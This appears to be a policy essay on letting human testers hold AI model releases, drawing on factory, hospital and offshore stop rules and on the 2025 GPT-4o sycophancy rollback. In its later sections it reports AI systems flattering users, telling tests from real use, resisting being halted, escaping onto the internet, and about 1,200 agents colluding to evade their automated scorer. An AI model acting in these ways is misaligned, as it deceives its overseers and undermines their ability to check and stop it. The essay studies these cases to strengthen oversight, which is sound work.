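Stops during training can't replace a stop on the finished candidate, because a tester can't judge the whole model's personality until it exists.

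### Harm to people the tester never meets

In the back surgery that Day and Paige described, the anaesthetist could watch the patient's blood pressure fall. Someone testing an AI model sees only the test conversations. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations, and a tester has 200 conversations with it. The tester has about a 2% chance of seeing any dangerous advice. Twenty testers would have a 33% chance between them. If users then had ten million conversations a day with the launched model, it would give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them.

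Hands-on testing is therefore a poor way to find rare harms, even if testers have the right to stop a launch. It is more useful for faults that affect a large share of replies, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

Seeing the victim also doesn't guarantee that people will stop the machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was plain and anyone was allowed to press the button, but nobody there had the job of pressing it.

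A car plant is a better comparison here than an operating theatre, where staff know who the patient is. Toyota's workers don't know who will drive the car, but they still pull the cord over a faulty seat belt because they are responsible for the part in front of them. An AI tester could similarly be responsible for a reply without knowing who would have received it.

Amazon's approach becomes useful after launch. Its agents knew about defects because they talked to customers all day. An AI company's support staff and the people who read its complaints and feedback are in a similar position during a staged rollout. The company could give them the right to freeze the rollout at its current share of users when the same complaint keeps coming in.

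Perez gives some reason to think that authority is often the missing element. He had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, it was mostly the technical ability to stop. These proportions are rough, because incident collections depend on what people report and a language model's judgment of what could have been stopped is open to dispute. The difference between the two groups is still plausible, since a company can nearly always switch off a chatbot and the difficulty is in deciding to do so.

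### Undoing a launch

An AI launch can sometimes be reversed, unlike a wrong amputation. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update within days. When a rollback is possible, the case for stopping a launch beforehand is weaker, because stopping it prevents only the harm that would occur before the rollback.

In the earlier break-even example, a defect caused a loss 200 times the cost of a stop, the check found half of real defects, and stopping was worthwhile at a 1% chance of a defect. If the company would notice the defect and roll back in time to prevent 90% of the harm, the remaining loss is only 20 times the cost of a stop, and the threshold rises to 10%. For weights that anyone can download, rollback prevents almost nothing, so the threshold stays near 1%. A suspicion too weak to delay an ordinary ChatGPT update could therefore be enough to delay an open-weight release. Alaga and Schuett's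 *Coordinated pausing* goes further and advises developers in their scheme not to publish the weights of their most advanced models at all, since they could not restrict access afterwards.

The 90% figure is an assumption that depends on how soon someone notices the problem. Flattery was obvious within a weekend. If a model slowly made lonely users more dependent on it, the evidence might take months to appear, and rollback would come too late for many of them.

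Rollback is also harder for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer writing on tianpan.co (2026) pointed out that the usual remedy of going back to yesterday's code fails when the supplier has changed the weights under the same model name, because the fault isn't in the customer's code.

Withdrawing a launched model affects everyone who has begun to use it, whereas a hold before launch takes nothing away from anyone. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, as Perez describes, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Few people had probably come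 to depend on the model in three days, and the same withdrawal after a year would have been much more disruptive.

### What a delay gives to rivals

Developers often say that they cannot slow down alone. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that a laboratory earns back the cost of training a leading model in the first few months of broad release, according to a summary by SmarterX. If so, each week of delay threatens the business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the wider problem, in which everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but any one that slows alone risks losing to the rest.

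The cost of delaying a launch depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose a new model would bring in revenue at a steady rate for 90 days, until a rival releases a better one. A two-day delay would cost 2.2% of that revenue, a two-week delay 16%, and a 90-day delay all of it. The actual losses would be somewhat smaller, because the old model keeps bringing in revenue during the delay.

Developers already accept delays of this size. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest, and it paused training several times that year for its own reasons. In August it slowed work on Astra without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

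An industry-wide slowdown, which developers say they cannot manage alone, is a different proposal. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole industry. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Alaga and Schuett describe one such scheme. When a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and the others are told and pause work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety conditions. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for triggering a pause because it is so intrusive, and they worry that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law.

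| | Tester's hold | Coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One person's suspicion | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities |
| What stops | One release candidate | Similar models at every participating developer |
| Length | Hours or days | Until the developers meet agreed safety conditions |
| What it needs | One company's own rule | Public pressure, an agreement, a shared auditor or a law |

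A short hold also differs from the prisoner's dilemma because the company that delays its launch gets much of the benefit. OpenAI would have gained from avoiding an embarrassing rollback, whatever its competitors did. The competitive argument is stronger when outsiders would bear most of the harm, since the company then gains less by preventing it.

Repairing a fault will probably delay a launch more than the hold that uncovers it. If two days of checking reveal a fault that needs a month of retraining, the company has to choose between a month's delay and a launch it knows to be faulty. A manager racing a competitor may prefer not to find out. A tester with the right to stop a launch can make the company look at a problem but can't make it take the time to repair it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable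 safety bars. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, added that market pressure would partly determine how long that lasts.

### Stops used to press a view on policy

Many AI employees have strong opinions about what their companies should do. In February 2026, two coalitions that included staff from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of AI products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). An employee who thinks the whole AI race is reckless could sincerely see danger in every release candidate, and a right to stop on suspicion would let that person stop each launch. The evidence on misuse in other industries is thin and offers little reassurance about a workforce like this one.

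Hastings-Woodhouse considered the related danger that someone might sabotage a project while claiming to be worried about safety. One remedy would be to let staff request a pause but not impose one, and to require a compliance or risk team to review requests quickly. She leaned towards an immediate right to halt because a loss of control might unfold within hours or minutes, and she expected that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit sabotage.

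That reason for haste mostly doesn't apply to an ordinary launch, because nothing happens until the company releases the model. A request would protect users just as well if the company could not launch while it was pending, but that condition would make the request a hold.

A hold that expires after a day or two gives a campaigner little leverage. Strikers put pressure on an employer by staying out, but a tester whose objection fails the check can't prolong the hold. Fifty employees taking turns with a day each could still delay a launch for seven weeks, so the rule would have to allow one hold per concern instead of one per person.

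It also helps to ask whether a test could prove the objector wrong. If a tester says that the model encourages rash decisions, investigators can test the claim. No test result could settle an objection to selling the model to the military, so that objection should go to the company's leaders. Some concerns may involve both. A tester who reports that a model recommends military strikes too readily may also be a pacifist, but investigators can measure the behaviour, and the tester's motive matters less if they find it.

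### Who works the line when models do the work

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Automated monitors flag faulty training environments, and teams of agents attack the systems that contain other agents. The model does much of the work that an assembler does on a production line, and people increasingly resemble team leaders, who respond when called.

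A monitor that halts work on its own is closer to Toyoda's self-stopping loom than to the cord. *Customer Service Andon Cord* (Abilla, 2013) draws this contrast in describing Amazon, where Abilla once worked. Besides the cord for customer service agents, Amazon had software that detected when a rented film had played badly and refunded the customer without waiting for a complaint.

Several of the reasons people keep quiet, such as fear for their careers or deference to a surgeon, don't apply to monitors, which can also watch thousands of runs at once. People can also notice a warning without understanding it. McKee and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

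But the loom detected only one fault, which its inventor had foreseen. A monitor for hacking would not have detected that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and automated monitoring is weakest on the vague problems that hands-on testers are there to find. Monitors can catch foreseen faults, as the loom did, but a person still needs the authority to stop a launch. In an automated laboratory, the best candidates are probably the people who read the model's conversations and judge the monitors' alerts, whatever their job title.

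Their position will get harder as building speeds up. McKee and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long they spend building a system and how long they spend checking it. For example, if a model takes 60 days to build and six to test by hand, testing is 9% of the total time. If automation cuts building to 12 days and testing still takes six, testing becomes a third of the total and the obvious step to shorten.

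Cars and looms also do not resist being stopped, but Perez argues that a capable AI system may work around an attempt to halt it, and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such resistance is a serious problem with an agent that is already running, but it matters less for a release, because the company only has to decide not to launch the candidate.

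A model could still resist a stop earlier, by giving the tester no reason to call one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which would let a model behave well during tests. She would also bar whoever carries out a pause from interacting with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

A developer might go further and let AI testers raise flags. It could run many of them cheaply, and a human could check each flag before it delayed anything. But if the AI testers raised no flags, it would be harder to trust that there were no problems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. If agents will cooperate to evade a scorer, a developer can't count on them to report one another.

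## How to write a stop rule for a model release

No AI developer appears to have published a rule that lets a tester hold a release, and nobody seems to have studied one in use. Anyone drafting such a rule has to borrow from other workplaces, and the evidence for each part is uneven. There is fairly good evidence that someone must be free to respond when a tester calls a stop, and it comes from car plants and software teams where workers could call one but nobody responded. The case for protecting the person who calls a stop rests on accident inquiries and interviews. How many people should have the right to call one, and how long a hold should last, can mostly be worked out by arithmetic.

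A few published rules can serve as partial templates. The US offshore regulation is the easiest to adapt because it is short and covers contractors, grounds for stopping and who can restart work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the best model for a deadline with a default. AI developers' broader safety policies help less, because the commitments to halt that METR found in them depend on dangerous capabilities and not on anyone's suspicion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began, tracks three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, and none of them covers a model that flatters people.

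| | Toyota's andon | Virginia Mason's alert | US offshore rule | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls it | Any worker on the line | Any employee | Anyone on the facility, including contractors | Monitoring software |
| Grounds | Any suspected problem | Anything that has harmed or could harm a patient | Harm that one could reasonably expect to be serious | A likely breach of a critical security boundary |
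| Who answers | A team leader, within seconds | A specialist on call, plus an executive for the gravest alerts | The person in charge of the job | Safety, security and research teams |
| What stops | The line, at the end of the work cycle | The activity that could harm the patient | The dangerous work | The activity that set off the alarm |
| Time allowed for a check | The rest of a cycle of under a minute | No limit on the halt; 24 hours to resolve the gravest alerts | No limit | 30 minutes |
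| Default at expiry | Stop | None | None | Pause |
| Who restarts | Nobody named; the problem must be resolved | Not published | The ultimate work authority | Not published |

### When a tester can call a hold

A company could allow holds only at the meeting that approves the launch, as in the surgical time-out, but staff would have to raise every objection when a delay is most conspicuous. It could instead let testers call a hold at any time from the assembly of the release candidate to the end of the rollout, as Toyota's workers can pull the cord at any point in a shift. It could also let staff call holds on individual training environments, which would give them regular practice.

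Scheduled questions work well with a standing right to object. Someone would ask the testers for objections before the A/B test and again before the rollout, and testers could still speak up in between. Asking before the A/B test matters because OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o against a favourable result from real users and went with the result. If the company had investigated the doubts earlier, it would not yet have had that result to weigh against them. OpenAI later wrote that hands-on testing should count for more "before making a model available to any of our users", which, taken literally, means before the A/B test.

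### Who holds the right

Letting more people call a hold increases the number of false stops. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of calling one mistakenly on any given candidate. With 20 testers, about a third of sound candidates would face at least one false stop, and with 500 employees, practically all would.

A hold of several days costs much more than a mistaken cord pull at Toyota, which is an argument for letting only the people who test the model or read its conversations call a hold. But an engineer or a support agent may notice something the testers missed, so there is also a case for including everyone. One compromise is to let anyone bring a concern to a tester, who can call a hold if the concern is specific enough to check, even if the tester doesn't share it.

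Contractors who test the model need the same right as employees to call a hold, and the offshore rule explicitly covers contractors. They also need more than a written policy, since the contractors on the Black Elk platform kept working for fear of losing their jobs. A developer could write into its contracts that a supplier will not lose work because one of its people called a hold.

Outside evaluators are a harder case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals for outside testing. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. The power to hold a release for a few days would go further than OpenAI's proposal and much less far than Anthropic's, and a company could grant it to an evaluator by contract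 without waiting for a law.

The evaluator would need a quick way to call a stop. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the two teams met about once a week. That suited their work, which alternated between attacking a prototype and repairing it, but a concern held until the next weekly meeting could easily come too late to stop a launch.

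### What the caller has to say

An agreed phrase would make clear whether a tester is asking for a delay or only passing on an impression. In the GPT-4o case, it is still unclear which the testers meant. Surgical teams that have learned to treat "this is a safety issue" as a request to stop do not have to guess what a colleague means. A tester could start a hold by writing "I am calling a hold on this candidate".

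A stricter rule would require an example, such as a reply that seems to break the Model Spec. This would make the check easier and discourage idle calls for a hold, but it would exclude testers who have noticed something across many conversations and can't point to a single example. Requiring a measured result would defeat the purpose, since a tester with a failed metric does not need a hold.

The phrase alone should be enough to start a hold. Within a few hours, the tester would write down what they saw, in which conversations if possible, and what result would make them drop the concern. A tester who can't name such a result would work one out with the people doing the check. If they can't think of a test to try, the hold ends early. Holds over objections to company policy would end the same way, because no test of the model could settle them.

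An agreed phrase for calling a stop helps only people who have already decided to speak. The Boston anaesthetists mostly said they stayed silent because they were unsure about the problem, and a low standard of evidence for calling a stop addresses that more directly than an agreed phrase does.

### Who answers, and how fast

The launch manager knows the candidate best but has the strongest reason to want it shipped. A committee is more neutral but takes time to assemble. The arrangement closest to Toyota's and Virginia Mason's is to have one person on call, from outside the launch team, who answers stop calls and finds people who can run the checks.

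That person would have little to do for much of the year if the company makes only five or six major launches. The finance department at Ford pressured Ford's team leaders for much the same reason. Staff who build new evaluations could take turns in the role, since a tester's unexplained complaint can help them design a new test.

Acknowledging an alert does not stop a run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's September incident, staff acknowledged the alert quickly but had to end the run by hand because the automatic stop failed. A release hold can avoid this problem because nothing has to be shut down. The software that publishes a new model can check for open holds and block the release while there is one.

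Because the launch is frozen, the response can be slower than at Toyota. Half an hour to acknowledge the call and four hours to start the first check seem reasonable, but nobody has evidence for those exact figures. How people respond may matter more than how quickly. Mark Graban argues on Lean Blog that the reputation a worker earns from pulling the cord depends on what the supervisor does in the first ten seconds.

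### What the hold stops

The narrowest hold would stop one change and let the rest of the update go ahead. This is attractive when the tester can name the change at fault. The GPT-4o testers could not, and removing one change from that update would have left a combination that nobody had tested.

Before launch, a hold would naturally apply to the whole release candidate. During a staged rollout, it could freeze the new version at its current share of users. The company would need stronger evidence to withdraw the model from people who already have it, partly because a hurried rollback can cause new faults.

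A hold on a release protects users but leaves the model running inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies had safety fears about models the public has never used. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That is a fair point, so the hold should also cover internal use if a tester's concern is about what a model does with tools or network access. If the concern is about tone, internal use can continue and may produce useful examples.

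### How long it lasts, and the default at expiry

A hold could last a day, three days, or until someone clears it. A day is enough to find out whether anyone can test the concern, but not always enough to build the test. A hold with no limit, as in the offshore rule, makes sense where the danger is obvious and a repair will end it, but for a vague worry it would amount to a veto.

A hold that starts at 24 hours and extends to 72 if there is still a useful check to run would keep most false stops short. The rule also has to state whether weekends count, because 72 hours from a Thursday afternoon include only about one working day unless staff work the weekend. Each concern should get only one hold, so that colleagues cannot take turns stopping the release over it.

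OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires a pause unless the teams can conclusively show that the alarm was false. This works for a security boundary because an agent either crossed it or did not. The same default would make a hold over a chatbot's tone permanent, because nobody can conclusively show that the tone is fine.

The opposite default, launching when time runs out, has a worse flaw. A manager who wanted to launch could simply wait. Toyota avoids this by stopping the line if no leader comes, and a release rule can do the same by making the default depend on the checks:

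- If nobody has finished the agreed checks, the hold continues.
- If the checks support the concern, the company treats it as a known fault and decides whether to repair it.
- If the checks find nothing, the launch may go ahead, but to a small share of users at first, with someone assigned to look for the problem the tester described.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the last option is not available, and a senior person should have to accept in writing that the tester may be right and that the company cannot recall the model.

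### Who lifts the hold, and what they record

A senior member of staff who is not responsible for the launch date could decide when to lift a hold, as one designated person does on an offshore rig. Requiring the consent of the person who called it would give that person a veto, and letting the launch manager lift it alone would make the hold little more than a request. Ending a hold before the checks are finished should take two people, as overruling an alert does at Virginia Mason.

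It helps to agree at the outset on the condition for restarting. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, after the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming. An outsider could in principle verify that the gap was closed, but OpenAI did not specify how much red-teaming it would do, so only OpenAI could say when it had done enough.

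A release rule should require a record of what the caller saw and of the decision to restart. OpenAI's governance framework already has the company write down why it accepts a model's severe risks, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning may no longer hold. The person lifting a hold could do the same in half a page that gives the caller's own words, the times, the checks and their results, the reason for the decision, and what would show it to be wrong. The record should also note whether the caller still objects, because the officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know that the engineers still opposed it.

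When a hold reveals a fault, the team should also write a test for it. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed in its long-running model into new evaluations, and improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

### How the company treats the caller

Graban describes why a worker might keep quiet even without any threat. Pulling the cord immediately lights a lamp and attaches the worker's name to whatever follows, while the consequences of staying silent come later and fall on nobody in particular. In November 2026, AI employees anonymously told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety. Anonymous claims are weak evidence about what the leaders would do, but the anonymity is fairly good evidence that some staff don't feel safe objecting openly.

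Full anonymity protects the caller best, but it hinders the check most because the people running it need to ask the caller what they saw. Naming the caller makes questioning easy but also exposes them to blame. A compromise is to tell only the person on call and the checkers, although in a team of a dozen testers everyone may guess the name. With any of these options, the company could adopt the Canadian standard for penalties, under which an employer can reclaim pay only from someone who knew that their refusal was unwarranted.

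Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* describes a monthly award for an alert that led to an exceptional solution. A developer that rewarded only the holds that found a fault would encourage testers to wait until they were sure. Thanking everyone who calls a hold avoids this and costs nothing. At the request of staff, the hospital also introduced a way for them to track what happens to their alerts. A tester who can see that colleagues ran the checks is more likely to call another hold, even if the checks found nothing.

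### Rehearsing a stop

On 18 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's automatic stop failed, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced AI models and to check regularly that it works. Release holds need similar checks, and the simplest is to call a practice hold and see whether the publishing software blocks the launch. The company should also test this when the person on call is asleep or the main messaging system is down. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before he resigned, argues for this kind of redundancy. He wants AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, where no single failure should lead to disaster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

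To test its staff as well as its software, a developer could occasionally give testers a candidate with a planted fault, such as a version trained to flatter, without warning them. It would then know how many noticed the fault and how many of those called a hold. Testers get little practice from launches alone, and the drills would add to it. With five launches a year and one drill a month, they would have 17 occasions to use their judgment instead of five. Staff would have to know that such drills happen, or they might feel tricked. A planted fault may also be easier to spot than a real one.

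### A 72-hour hold on the GPT-4o update

If a tester had called a 72-hour hold on Thursday 24 April 2025, just before OpenAI began rolling out the model, the hold would have ended on Sunday 27 April, the day OpenAI actually realised the model was misbehaving.

A three-day delay would have caused little disruption. OpenAI had been releasing a major GPT-4o update about every 73 days, so three days was about 4% of the usual gap between updates. The older version was already running. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it had no public date to miss. If ten people had worked on the checks for three days at an assumed $2,000 a day each, the checks would have cost $60,000.

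Estimating the exposure requires more guesswork. The estimate here assumes that the rollout and the rollback each took two days at a steady pace, and that 100 million people used GPT-4o in ChatGPT each day. OpenAI has not published the number of daily users for that week, and the results are proportional to it.

| Day | Average share of users on the new version | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | 25% | Began the rollout |
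| Friday 25 April | 75% | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 April | 100% | Watched early use |
| Sunday 27 April | 100% | Changed the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | 75% | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | 25% | Completed it |

The first four days add up to three full days of exposure, or 300 million user-days. The last two days add another 100 million, but the new system prompt limits the harm during them.

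Most of those people probably got a slightly too agreeable answer and were unharmed. The serious harm would have fallen on people in a bad mental state. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week were expressing severe mental distress in conversations with ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the number in April was half that, and each person appeared on one day of the week, about 210,000 of them used ChatGPT during the three full days. If flattery made things worse for one in a hundred, which is purely an assumption, it harmed about 2,100 people.

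Whether the hold would have avoided any of this depends on what it found.

| Result of the hold | What follows | Exposure before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flattery | OpenAI repairs the update before launch | None |
| Finds nothing | Full launch on Sunday | 300 million user-days, three days later |
| Finds nothing | 5% of users for three days, with staff looking for odd behaviour | 15 million user-days, if they notice it in that time |

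OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, and the testers had complained about tone, so the hold might well have found nothing. But the checkers would have had a place to start, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk. They could have written prompts for each passage of the Model Spec that a change of tone might affect, then compared the two versions.

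To test for sycophancy, evaluators can use prompts where an honest answer disagrees with the user, such as a request for praise of a terrible business plan. Suppose the old version agreed with the user 20% of the time and the new one 40%. A test with 100 prompts for each version would find a statistically significant difference almost nine times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would require about 1,100 prompts for each version. Three days is long enough for either test, especially if another model helps with the grading.

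Checkers could also have read the comments and conversations from the A/B test, whose summary scores had shown only that users liked the model. They could have repeated the prompts with saved memories switched on. OpenAI later found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, which a tester using a fresh account would have missed. OpenAI had tried many of the adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have run the same prompts on those versions to find which change was responsible.

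In the earlier GPT-4o calculation, a hold breaks even when the harm from a real problem is 10 times the loss from the delay, assuming the checks find half of such problems. If they find one in five, the harm has to be 25 times the loss, and if they find one in 20, 100 times. Users lose so little from a three-day delay to a subtle improvement that the hold looks justified at 10 and 25 times, and probably at 100.

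A small rollout is the best safeguard when checks miss a problem. Even 5% of users would have been five million people a day, enough to produce many complaints. But OpenAI had already shown the model to a small group in its A/B test and missed the problem, so a small rollout would have helped only if people had been reading the model's responses as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

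### How an outsider can tell whether the rule works

Graban tests a stop rule by asking whether anyone used it in the past month and what happened to them. A company that can't answer has a problem to fix first. Model launches are too rare for one month to show much, so an outsider could instead ask for four numbers about the last ten release candidates.

| Measure | How to count it | What should cause concern |
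|---|---|---|
| Stops per candidate | Holds divided by release candidates | None over many candidates, and few in drills with planted faults |
| Response time | From the call to the freeze, and from the call to the first check | The company counts only the time to acknowledgement |
| Share that led to a change | Holds after which the company changed the model, its tests or its rollout, divided by all holds | A figure near zero or near 100% |
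| Share overridden and later regretted | Overridden holds whose concern proved right after launch, divided by all overridden holds | A figure well above the rate of faults in launches that nobody held |

Drill results belong beside the number of stops because they help explain a low number. There is no ideal share of stops that lead to a change. If nearly all do, testers are probably waiting for proof before they call one, and if almost none do, either testers are calling stops carelessly or the checks are too weak to find anything.

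The share of overridden holds that the company later regretted is the most informative figure and the hardest to collect, because someone has to go back, perhaps 90 days after each launch, and compare what the caller said with what users experienced. It also has to be compared with how often launches without a hold went wrong. Suppose a company overrode six holds and regretted three, while two of its 20 launches without a hold turned out to have a serious fault. The testers' doubts would then seem to predict faults, since half of the launches they doubted went wrong, compared with a tenth of the others. But at five launches a year it would take more than five years to gather those numbers, and a gap that large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. An outsider will learn more, and sooner, from the written record of a single overridden hold.

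Developers already have places to publish the figures. OpenAI issues system cards for major launches and promised in 2025 to list known limitations when it announces smaller updates. Reporting holds model by model could pressure testers not to spoil a launch, so a yearly total may be safer. General Motors' Oshawa plant had a target for reducing cord pulls, and a developer could easily end up with a similar target without meaning to if journalists treated every hold as a scandal.

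An anonymous staff survey would be harder for a company to game, as long as most people answer it. At Virginia Mason, participation in the safety survey rose from 16% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. In 2013, 80% of answers indicated that staff speak up freely. That result would have been much weaker evidence at 16% participation, because people who are afraid to call a hold may also be afraid to fill in the survey.
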